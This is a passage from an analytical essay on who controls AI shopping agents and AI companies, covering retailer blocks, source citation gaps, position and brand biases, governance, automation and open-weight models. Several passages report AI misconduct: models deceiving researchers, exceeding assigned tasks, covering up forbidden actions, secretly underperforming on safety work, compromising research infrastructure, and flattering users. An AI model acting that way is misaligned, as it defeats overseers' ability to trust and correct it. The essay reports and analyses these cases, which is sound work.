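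Amazon's decision probably affects more purchases than any other retailer's. PYMNTS reports that 59.7% of consumers' most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's website. A person presumably completed most of these purchases by hand, as Amazon prefers.

Amazon had previously tried to keep agents out through the courts. On August 4 an appeals court threw out the March order that had barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon accounts, saying the order "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that the agent had broken computer-hacking law (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In their view the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction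 blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). The court let its ruling stand on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon lost in court and still shut out Muse ten days later. The ruling is also weak evidence about who has effective control. Under it, the user is the person who enters the store, but she may still have no say in which of its products the agent picks.

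When a shop's owner never makes a decision about agents, the default setting determines whether agents can buy there. OpenAI's checkout protocol requires merchants to apply and submit a product catalogue, and Google's requires them to publish a file on their website. Four months after Google's protocol launched, a scan of more than three million websites found the file on only 26, according to PPC Land. If a company that runs online stores for merchants turned a protocol on for every merchant that didn't object, agents could suddenly buy from a very large number of shops whose owners had done nothing.

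In all these cases, people's decisions changed, or would have changed, what agents bought. But many of those people work for retailers. To the extent that access disputes are evidence that control is concentrating, they suggest that Amazon and Walmart will share that control with the AI developers.

### What ChatGPT and Gemini consult

A provider also determines, by design or by accident, where its agent looks for information. The Autorité de la concurrence tested this between May 20 and 30, 2026. It asked ChatGPT and Gemini, with web search on, 350 questions from would-be buyers and 200 follow-up questions about completing the purchase. The questions covered electronics, household appliances, hotels and transport. PPC Land describes the results in detail.

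For questions about finding a product, ChatGPT consulted Reddit 87.4% of the time but cited it in only 1.0% of its answers. It consulted Wikipedia for 32.0% of these questions and cited it in 3.5% of answers. Gemini's most frequent source for these questions was YouTube, at 19.4%. For questions about completing a purchase, Gemini relied on the price-comparison site Idealo 87.0% of the time and the French retailer Cdiscount 62.5% of the time, far more than ChatGPT did. ChatGPT often translated French questions into English before searching, which helps explain why French users got so many English-language sources.

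A shopper who reads only the citations would therefore have a poor idea of what shaped the answer. If ChatGPT recommended a washing machine because Reddit users liked it, she would rarely see Reddit mentioned. A seller who knew this could try to influence the discussions there.

The regulator warned that its results "are not statistically significant" and describe only May 2026. But chance alone can't explain the gap between ChatGPT's figure for Reddit, 87.4%, and Gemini's, which was at most 19.4%. In a random sample of 350 questions, the margin of error on ChatGPT's figure would be about 3.5 percentage points. However, the regulator wrote the questions itself, for four kinds of purchase, and sent them through developer interfaces, so shoppers' own questions might produce different sources.

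The test also can't show why the sources differ. Google owns YouTube, so Gemini's use of it could be an attempt to favour a Google service or just a result of YouTube having many product reviews, and the visits would look the same in either case.

The two assistants also present their advice differently. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of the consumer versions, found that ChatGPT recommended products in the first person in 79% of its answers, compared with 7% for Gemini. ChatGPT called a product the best in 73% of answers, compared with 43% for Gemini. Someone at each company may have chosen its assistant's style, or the style may have emerged in training. Either way, it could affect how many alternatives a shopper considers.

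### Eight identical products

Some patterns in what agents buy are so odd that it's hard to imagine anyone intended them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store where Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shopped. The store showed eight products in two rows of four. The study covered eight product categories, including washing machines and staplers, and the prompt asked only for a product that would suit a typical person.

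In each of 500 trials per category, the researchers shuffled the products' positions and randomly changed their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. Since chance decided which product appeared where, a product that sold better in one position could not owe this to its quality. They then estimated a score *U* for each product by adding up the effects of its position, badges, price and other features. The probability that an agent buys product *j* is

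P(*j*) = e^*U*(*j*) / (e^*U*(1) + e^*U*(2) + … + e^*U*(8)).

For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, and the second column added 0.557 compared with the fourth. A machine in the second place of the top row was therefore e^1.781, or about 5.9, times as likely to be Claude's choice as an identical machine at the bottom right. The same calculation for all three models gives these probabilities for eight identical products, each of which an unbiased shopper would pick 12.5% of the time:

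| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Bottom row, last | 5% | 4% | 12% |

Telling the agents to ignore position did little to remove the effect. The effect also persisted when the agents received a plain ranked list instead of a web page, so it does not come from how the models process images.

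The agents also concentrated their purchases on a few products when only the positions varied. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold. If everyone shopped through these agents, a good stapler could lose all its customers without anyone rejecting it.

A model update could also change market shares suddenly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row, and sales shifted substantially between products. Sales would have stayed as they were if Google's staff had decided not to release the update. But that decision didn't amount to control over sales, because it's very unlikely that anyone at Google meant to change which staplers sold.

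Retailers and sellers can use these habits to their advantage. A retailer's "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini, while a "Sponsored" badge lowered it slightly. Retailers decide which products get these badges and where each product appears. Sellers can tailor their product descriptions to agents. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to a given agent, and the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a mouse pad's share by 21.8 points.

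The three models date from 2025, and newer ones may have different habits, though not necessarily fewer. Newer models in the study were better at following instructions and finding the cheapest product, but GPT-4.1 still missed the cheapest of otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the discount was small.

### A taste that models share

Parikh's experiments help explain where such preferences come from. Most models output Nike when asked to name a running shoe, but Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. The most common brand differed between these two types of prompt in 26 of the 42 categories, usually shifting from a market leader to a smaller or more specialist brand, such as from Google to DuckDuckGo. Models from different companies also tended to switch to the same brand.

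Parikh traced the change in three openly published models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The largest shift came when developers trained the models on pairs of answers, one marked as better. At this stage, the probability of choosing the newly favoured brand over the market leader rose by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet the training examples hardly mentioned the brands. In the 260,000 pairs used for one model, the better answer named the favoured brand three times.

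Parikh suspects that the brand preferences come from the AI models that judge which answers are better. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had rated the answers used to train one of the three models. Where GPT-4o and the untrained model preferred different brands, this training moved the choice towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 percentage points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. If that is right, OpenAI influenced the recommendations of another organisation's model without controlling it, through ratings that had almost nothing to do with shopping.

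Models do not favour small brands in general. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) offered three models ten skincare products with the same price, rating and description, one with a real brand name and nine with invented names. The models never recommended an invented brand, although random choice would have picked one 90% of the time. Brooks and DuckDuckGo are smaller than Nike and Google, but people have written a great deal about them. A new company that nobody has written about will find it much harder to get recommended.

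These preferences are also stable. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models on the same 207 questions. In at least half the topics, each model's favourite appeared among its top five recommendations more than 80% of the time.

Being able to switch agents protects users less when competing agents favor the same products. If one company steered its agent towards Brooks, a runner could get a different answer from another company's agent. But if every company's model has learned to recommend Brooks, switching won't help, and no single executive could end the pattern across the market by changing their mind.

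### AI-written descriptions and better negotiators

Models may also favour text that models wrote, as Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In a test covering 109 products, GPT-4 chose between products using one description by a person and one by a language model. It preferred the model's description in 87% to 88% of cases, according to a summary in Cognitive Bleed's *AI Research Briefs*. With the abstracts of 100 scientific papers, the figure was 77%. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since a model may write clearer descriptions than a busy seller.

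A newer result suggests that the choice of model matters too. AI systems that screen job applications may favour résumés written by the same model that does the screening, according to a working paper that the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026) described in June. If shopping agents behave the same way, sellers would do best to write their product descriptions with the model that most buyers' agents use. That model's developer would then gain sellers as customers too, whether or not it planned to.

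In Anthropic's Project Deal, the trial market described in the last section, stronger models won better prices, though people rated the deals as equally fair. Nobody had told the stronger model to take advantage of the weaker one's users. But a provider decides which customers get its best model and at what price. Once it knows that the better model wins better terms, it also knows that this decision affects how much its other customers pay.

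### When an accident becomes a decision

Suppose an AI company discovers that its agent favours whichever product appears first in a list. Until then, the bias had shifted money between sellers without anyone deciding that it should. The company's managers could now have the agent shuffle every list before the model reads it. Position would still affect each purchase, but eight identical products would each be bought one time in eight on average. If the managers leave the bias alone because the shops that benefit pay higher fees, they are steering purchases, even though they never wrote an instruction to do so.

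Managers who know about a bias may still not know how to remove it. Telling the model to ignore position did not work, and since Parikh found almost no brands in the training examples, a developer could not remove the preference for Brooks by deleting the examples that mention it. But providers may be able to override a preference they can't explain. Salvi's chatbots successfully promoted randomly chosen books, whatever preferences the five models had acquired in training. A provider that wanted to could probably make its model promote Nike in the same way.

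Sellers and retailers may learn about an agent's bias before the provider does, since researchers publish their findings openly. A retailer could then charge sellers for the positions that agents favour. The retailer would gain control over those purchases, which nobody controlled before, and the provider's managers might never notice.

Accidental biases are weak evidence for either of the two main fears. They do not show that executives are directing what people buy, or that humans have lost the ability to direct it, because in most cases nobody has yet tried. The evidence for concentration is stronger, since retailers have openly used their power over access, and experiments show that a provider could redirect a large share of choices with a single instruction. If a provider's managers seriously tried to remove a bias and couldn't, that would be evidence that everyone had lost control.

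## Whether company leaders control their own systems and businesses

Anyone who expects control to concentrate in AI companies assumes that their leaders already have control. Suppose the head of Meta wanted Muse to stop favouring whichever washing machine a shop lists first. He would need a model that responds to training, a company that carries out his decision, and enough freedom from rivals and creditors to stick to it. If any of these were missing, his control over what Muse buys would be partly nominal.

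### Getting models to behave as intended

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and praised their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the launch, some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but other tests looked good and managers went ahead.

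OpenAI found safety problems in GPT-6.1 Astra before launch. On September 28, 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release the model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). During internal tests, the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

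OpenAI's managers could decide whether people used these models, but they had not got the behaviour they wanted. They could refuse what they were offered, as the woman at her approval screen could, but they could also order another attempt with different training. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

A company can refuse to release a faulty model only if it notices the fault. Suppose 30% of the models a company trains have a serious fault, and its tests catch 90% of those and never reject a good model. About 4% of the models it releases will then be faulty. If its tests catch only half of the faulty models, about 18% of the models it releases will be faulty.

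Tests may well be getting less reliable. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, warns that reading a model's output and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as the model writes down less of its thinking. His *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

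Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If the same is true of shopping agents, a developer could train one to ignore the order of washing machines on a page and find that it still favours the first hotel in a list.

Companies have more success with faults they can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned each one a known fault, such as deception or flattery. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and repeated whatever improved the model's scores on public safety tests. The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults, largely without making the models less capable,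 and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also gave 28 experienced people up to eight hours to devise methods for the same tests, and the agents' best methods beat theirs.

A preference for the first product in a list is also easy to measure, so Meta could probably reduce it if it tried. It would be much harder to check whether a model would act as its developer wants in a situation no one has thought to test. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) describes current models as pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

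These cases show leaders whose models surprised them. That weakens the idea that executives can direct everything their agents do, but falls well short of showing that nobody can. In none of the cases did leaders know about a fault, try hard to remove it, and then find that they could neither remove it nor withdraw the model.

### Tasks and decisions inside the companies

AI agents now do much of the work at the companies that make them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI published on November 18. In October, OpenAI's agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The share rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers changed which tasks they handed over during those months, so some of the improvement may come from better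 delegation.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

These figures measure tasks, and a company can automate nearly all its tasks without automating its decisions. Suppose a head of research must choose between making the next model better at shopping and making it cheaper to run. She chooses shopping, and agents write all the code, run all the experiments and draft the final report. If they would have built the cheaper model had she chosen that, she has effective control over the project even though she did none of the work. Now suppose people write all the code, but she always picks whichever project an AI system recommends and would not notice a bad recommendation. She has lost control of the choice, even though the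 company has automated almost no tasks.

OpenAI states in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and choose whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company also classified its coding agents' text by type of work, using categories from the research group Epoch AI that range from deciding what to work on to communicating results. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text.

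That fraction is weaker evidence than it looks. Writing a training program may take thousands of lines, while choosing which model to train can take one sentence. Planning would therefore be a small part of what agents write even if they did all the planning.

Better evidence comes from decisions that changed what OpenAI did. On July 20, 2026, it shut down a computing service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On August 7, it restricted work on Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed.

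Researchers then used most of the freed computing power for other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says this offset about 85% of the fall in Astra's allocation. Those figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%. The managers clearly controlled which model their staff trained. They had not asked for less training overall, so we can't tell from this episode whether they could have achieved it. The episode does show that restricting one model is a poor way to slow the whole company down.

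AI may take over decisions gradually as people run out of time to check its work. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. If four agents each ask for approval 15 times a day, and a researcher needs eight minutes to check each request properly, checking them all takes eight hours. A researcher with other work will start approving some requests without reading them.

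Anthropic describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a fault in a data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer could say no, but may never have seen other repairs that Claude considered and rejected. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure.

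People intervene less often as agents improve, but this trend is hard to interpret. In the six months to July, people stepped in at least once during more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that share falls, the agents may be doing more of what people want, which would save researchers some time without reducing their control. But people may instead be checking less carefully, in which case researchers are losing control.

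AI has also begun to supply ideas. When OpenAI's staff sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage. Chen and colleagues found that giving their agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results. Someone must still decide whether to use an idea, but a manager who can't judge the ideas will find it hard to overrule the system that produced them.

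Faster AI progress may also give managers less time to decide. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic told investors in November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

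All of this concerns research departments. The managers who set a shopping agent's fees and ranking rules may delegate either more or less than researchers do. But their decisions are simpler, and they can check the accounts to see whether a new fee took effect.

### What leaders can afford to refuse

A chief executive who controls both the models and the staff may still feel unable to do what she thinks best, because a rival would take her customers or the company has bills to pay. Anthropic disclosed the size of its bills on November 2, when it updated the filing for its planned public share offering.

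Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The company mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing power rented on short contracts, which cost much more than long ones. The loss also includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss does not mean that the company is in trouble.

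The larger constraint is the roughly $895.4 billion that Anthropic has contracted to spend, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), a note for investors, reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the company would take in about $68 billion in those months, slightly less than these payments alone. About $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or can be canceled. The remaining $682 billion equals about ten years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

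Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its leaders could turn down a product worth $3 billion a year with little effect on the company. But they could not stop the company's growth for several years without breaking or renegotiating contracts that only a much larger company could pay for. They used their control in 2026 to sign those contracts, and so gave up some of the control they would otherwise have had later.

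Competitors limit them too. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. In an analysts' note written before the filing, PitchBook (2026) noted that Anthropic rents computing power from xAI, a direct competitor owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, and that either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. PitchBook estimated that moving out in a hurry would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. If Musk used that clause to pressure Anthropic, some control would pass from its few founders to one person.

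Companies do sometimes accept a commercial disadvantage. Gangwar notes that OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement at working without human help and had planned to launch it in October. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave only about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding security flaws, because it thought no company yet had strong enough safeguards for a broad release. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes the programme, in which the partners used the model to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities.

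Neither decision ruined the company that made it. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two smaller models the week before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so it still had new models to sell, and the replacement arrived within weeks of the original date. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was about twelve times as high as a year earlier. These cases show that leaders can give up some revenue for safety, but not that a leader could fall a year behind competitors and keep both the company's position and their own job.

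Some company leaders say they want to develop AI more slowly than they are doing now. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. He published this appeal the same weekend that OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research. In November he suggested that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, might help companies coordinate a slowdown, according to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026).

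Anthropic's position is similar. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the original filing that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. He also finds that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve AI that improves itself.

Each company keeps racing even though senior people at some of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. This is the best evidence for Kulveit's claim that the heads of institutions are closer to servants. But companies in Davidson's prisoner's dilemma would also race until they reached an agreement. A leader who can't slow the industry alone may be able to do so with four or five others. They have not yet made such an agreement, so none has failed.

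### Who holds the votes

In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* that the owners of large American companies no longer controlled them. Berle and Means defined control in practice as the power to choose the board of directors. They studied the 200 largest companies outside banking and found that in 44% of them, holding 58% of the group's wealth, no shareholder or group of shareholders owned enough to outweigh the managers. The largest shareholder of American Telephone and Telegraph, for example, owned less than 1% of it. Shareholders in these companies were too scattered to act together, so managers in effect chose the directors who were supposed to supervise them.

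They also described companies in which a small group kept control through a legal device. At the carmaker Dodge Brothers, most shares had no vote, so bankers could control the $130 million company by investing less than $2.25 million.

Today's providers mostly resemble Dodge Brothers.

| Company | Who has the deciding votes | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, through one share with 50.1% of the general vote | A trust that elects most of the directors |
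| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes directors | Microsoft and other investors, through their contracts and money |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with slightly over half of the votes at its parent, Alphabet | Chief executive Sundar Pichai, who manages the company |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | Other shareholders, who can't outvote him |

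The figure for Zuckerberg's share of the votes comes from Benzinga, a financial news site, and the figure for Page and Brin comes from Alphabet's annual reports. Meta and Alphabet have both issued a class of shares that carry ten votes each. If one person holds all of those shares and every other share carries one vote, that person can have 60% of the votes while owning 13% of the company.

Anthropic's founders have separated votes from ownership even further. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single "Class F" share that gives no right to profits and belongs to a company the seven founders set up. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that each founder also has about 240 million ordinary shares. That is roughly 1.4% of Anthropic, since 846.8 million shares are about 5%. The Next Web's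 *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* had put chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings but will keep their say over the Class F share.

The Banzhaf index from the committee example shows how little the public's votes will count. If all seven founders vote yes or no and the majority wins, one founder's vote decides the outcome when the other six split evenly. This happens in 20 of 64 cases, so each founder has an index of 5/16. The public shareholders have an index of 0, even if they all vote the same way. Anthropic warns them in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

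That would change if one founder left. Lichtenberg explains that when no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share follows the public's vote. Six founders would split evenly in 20 of the 64 possible votes, so the public shareholders, counted as one voter, would also have an index of 5/16, in effect taking the departed founder's place. The Class F share disappears once there have been fewer than three founders for 90 days.

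These scores do not cover the election of most directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the board, and its trustees, who include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, have no financial stake in the company. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so it may not have more power than the founders, even though a board can dismiss a chief executive.

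OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring gave the OpenAI Foundation about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. Later fundraising has changed those stakes, but the Foundation's power over the company's board does not depend on how much it owns. At the time of the restructuring, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the power to replace the company's directors lay mostly with those directors themselves.

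A board's legal power over its chief executive can prove nominal. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit exercised their legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Similarly, the independent directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose job was to guard the brand's social mission, tried to stop sales in territories that Israel controls. In 2022 the parent company, Unilever, overrode them and gave an Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell there. Fortune (2026) reports that two scholars, Fried and Reiter, think the directors' actions backfired entirely.

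In both cases, the people with formal authority lost to other people. Likewise, the shareholders Berle and Means studied had lost control to managers. When an owner, board or trust can't get its way, that is therefore weak evidence of human disempowerment, because control may just have passed to other people in the same company.

OpenAI's employees won in 2023 because the company could not run without them, and automation could change that. In the survey that accompanied OpenAI's November figures, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. If agents could replace most of the staff, a threat to resign would be much less effective, and whoever held the votes would have more control. Automation inside the companies would then concentrate control further before it threatened the people at the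 top.

AI systems could eventually threaten company leaders' control. Managers gained power over shareholders partly because they did the daily work and understood the business, and AI systems that did both would have the same advantage over managers. But American Telephone and Telegraph had hundreds of thousands of shareholders with no practical way to organise, whereas Anthropic's seven founders could agree in one meeting to replace an AI system that had stopped serving them, if they noticed the problem and still had people who could run the company without the system.

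## Whether users, rivals and governments can take control back

Even if the heads of AI companies control their own agents, other people may be able to overrule them. Users can leave, rivals can offer something better, and governments can give orders. For any of these groups to succeed, it has to make a demand, someone with the authority to grant it has to do so, and agents or companies then have to behave differently. Any of these steps can fail. A user can switch agents and still end up with the same washing machine, and a company that loses a case to a regulator can still reach the same result another way.

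### Users who want to leave

A person can switch agents without anyone's permission, so her difficulties come at the last step. One difficulty is the agent's stored history, which the Autorité de la concurrence warns makes an agent hard to leave. Suppose the woman with the broken washing machine has taught her agent her sizes, her allergies and which brands have let her down. If teaching a new agent takes three hours and she values her time at $20 an hour, switching is worthwhile only if her present agent's bad choices would cost her more than $60. If she could take the history with her and needed only 15 minutes to check it, that threshold would fall to $5.

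The regulator wants companies to let people switch agents without losing much information or functionality. So far this is only a demand, because the regulator's opinion doesn't bind any company.

When Meta removed ChatGPT from WhatsApp in January 2026, it tested whether users could take their conversations elsewhere. OpenAI had told users that WhatsApp does not support chat exports, and had urged them to link their WhatsApp number to a ChatGPT account by January 15 so that their old conversations would appear in OpenAI's own app. This helped people who wanted to keep using ChatGPT despite Meta, but not those who wanted to move their conversations to Gemini.

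A chatbot's share of traffic can fall without any of its users leaving, so ChatGPT's drop from 86% to 65%, which ICLE cites, does not by itself show that people switch easily. Suppose 86 million of 100 million people use ChatGPT. If another 100 million people start using assistants and 44 million of them choose ChatGPT, its share drops to 65% even though it has kept every user. To measure switching, researchers would have to follow the same people over time.

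The evidence is clearer for businesses. 华侨网's *真香！西方巨头悄悄换上中国AI模型，物美价廉且开放权重* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a *Financial Times* report, gives several examples. The delivery company DoorDash moved its simpler work to a model from China's Moonshot AI and kept Anthropic's Fable for the hardest work. One of its founders said the combination cost less and worked much better than Anthropic's models alone. Siemens uses models from China, France and the United States. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up, switched from Anthropic to DeepSeek, and its founder said this had saved millions of dollars.

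By their own accounts, these customers got through all three steps, but a founder who regretted switching would be less likely to announce it. The customers also employ engineers who can compare one model's work with another's, which households can't easily do. In Anthropic's trial market, people whose agents got worse prices did not notice.

### Easy to enter, hard to grow

Many companies want to compete. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, counted about 6,700 AI start-ups in Europe. Most probably don't make assistants, but that is still a large number compared with the three American companies that dominate the market for agents.

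The Autorité points out that a start-up can easily get a model but struggles to reach users whose phones and apps already come with a rival's assistant. Larger rivals also have more data. A company that runs a search engine can find and rank products for its agent, and one with years of shopping data knows what people tend to buy. Having less data is a smaller problem for specialised agents. An agent that only books trains can do well with timetables and fares.

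Growth is also expensive because each task costs money to run. PPC Land reports an estimate by the consultancy EY that using an agent to organise a complex task cost $1.20 on average in 2026, compared with 4 cents for a single chatbot response in 2023. The two figures cover different amounts of work, because an agent may search, compare and check many times before it finishes.

An agent that costs $1.20 a task to run would need a commission of about 0.6% to cover its running costs if every task ended in a $218 order, the average that Forter reported. If only one task in ten ended in an order, it would need 5.5%. A company can spread training costs over more users as it grows, but running costs rise with every task. Meta and Google can pay running costs out of advertising revenue for years, while a start-up has to find investors to cover them.

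A new company also has to follow technical standards that larger companies wrote. In April 2026, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the council that steers Google's checkout protocol, according to PPC Land. Google therefore has less power over the protocol, but the new members are mostly other large companies. Amazon now helps set rules for shopping agents while blocking Meta's agents from its own store.

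If a rival grows, its managers gain whatever control the old provider's managers lose. Users gain control only if providers change their behavior to avoid losing them, so how easy it is to switch matters even to users who never do.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models let a rival do without OpenAI or Google at one stage. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download the model, adapt it and run it on their own servers. In November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models.

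IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one of them summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. The two chairmen who signed the report are campaigning against such models, but these figures came from the companies.

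Airbnb and DoorDash have no contracts with Chinese developers and have paid them nothing. Alibaba therefore can't withdraw the models that Airbnb already runs or change how they answer. If training left Qwen with a preference for some brand, Airbnb's copy may still have it, but Alibaba can no longer adjust it, so Alibaba would influence Airbnb's assistant without controlling it. A developer could keep some control by hiding a preference in the model before publishing it, and the Homeland Security Committee warns that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

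Because the downloads are free, measures based on spending also miss most of this use. A market-share table based on revenue would not count Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges toward Alibaba's share.

DoorDash told the committees that it could leave most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but might need six months to replace one that it had built into a larger system. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen expect removal across the whole country to take several years and cost taxpayers billions if the models become established. The two estimates can both be right, because many buyers, unlike DoorDash, don't know which models they use. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot, and this became public only when an independent developer worked it out. A customer who moved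 to Cursor to avoid Moonshot's models could have ended up using a product built on one without knowing it. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" that would tell buyers which models a product contains.

Open models may also be less varied than you would expect from their number. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US government commission on China, Luong (2026) found more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Thousands of companies can own and run their own copies and still have assistants that inherited the same preferences.

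A downloaded model remains usable if its developer changes the terms, but its users may not be able to get newer versions. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. An old copy loses value as other models improve. The Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that a Chinese open model could build cyberattacks about as well as an American model from five months earlier. If that gap applied generally, a company that could get no newer open model would be about 17 months behind American models after a year.

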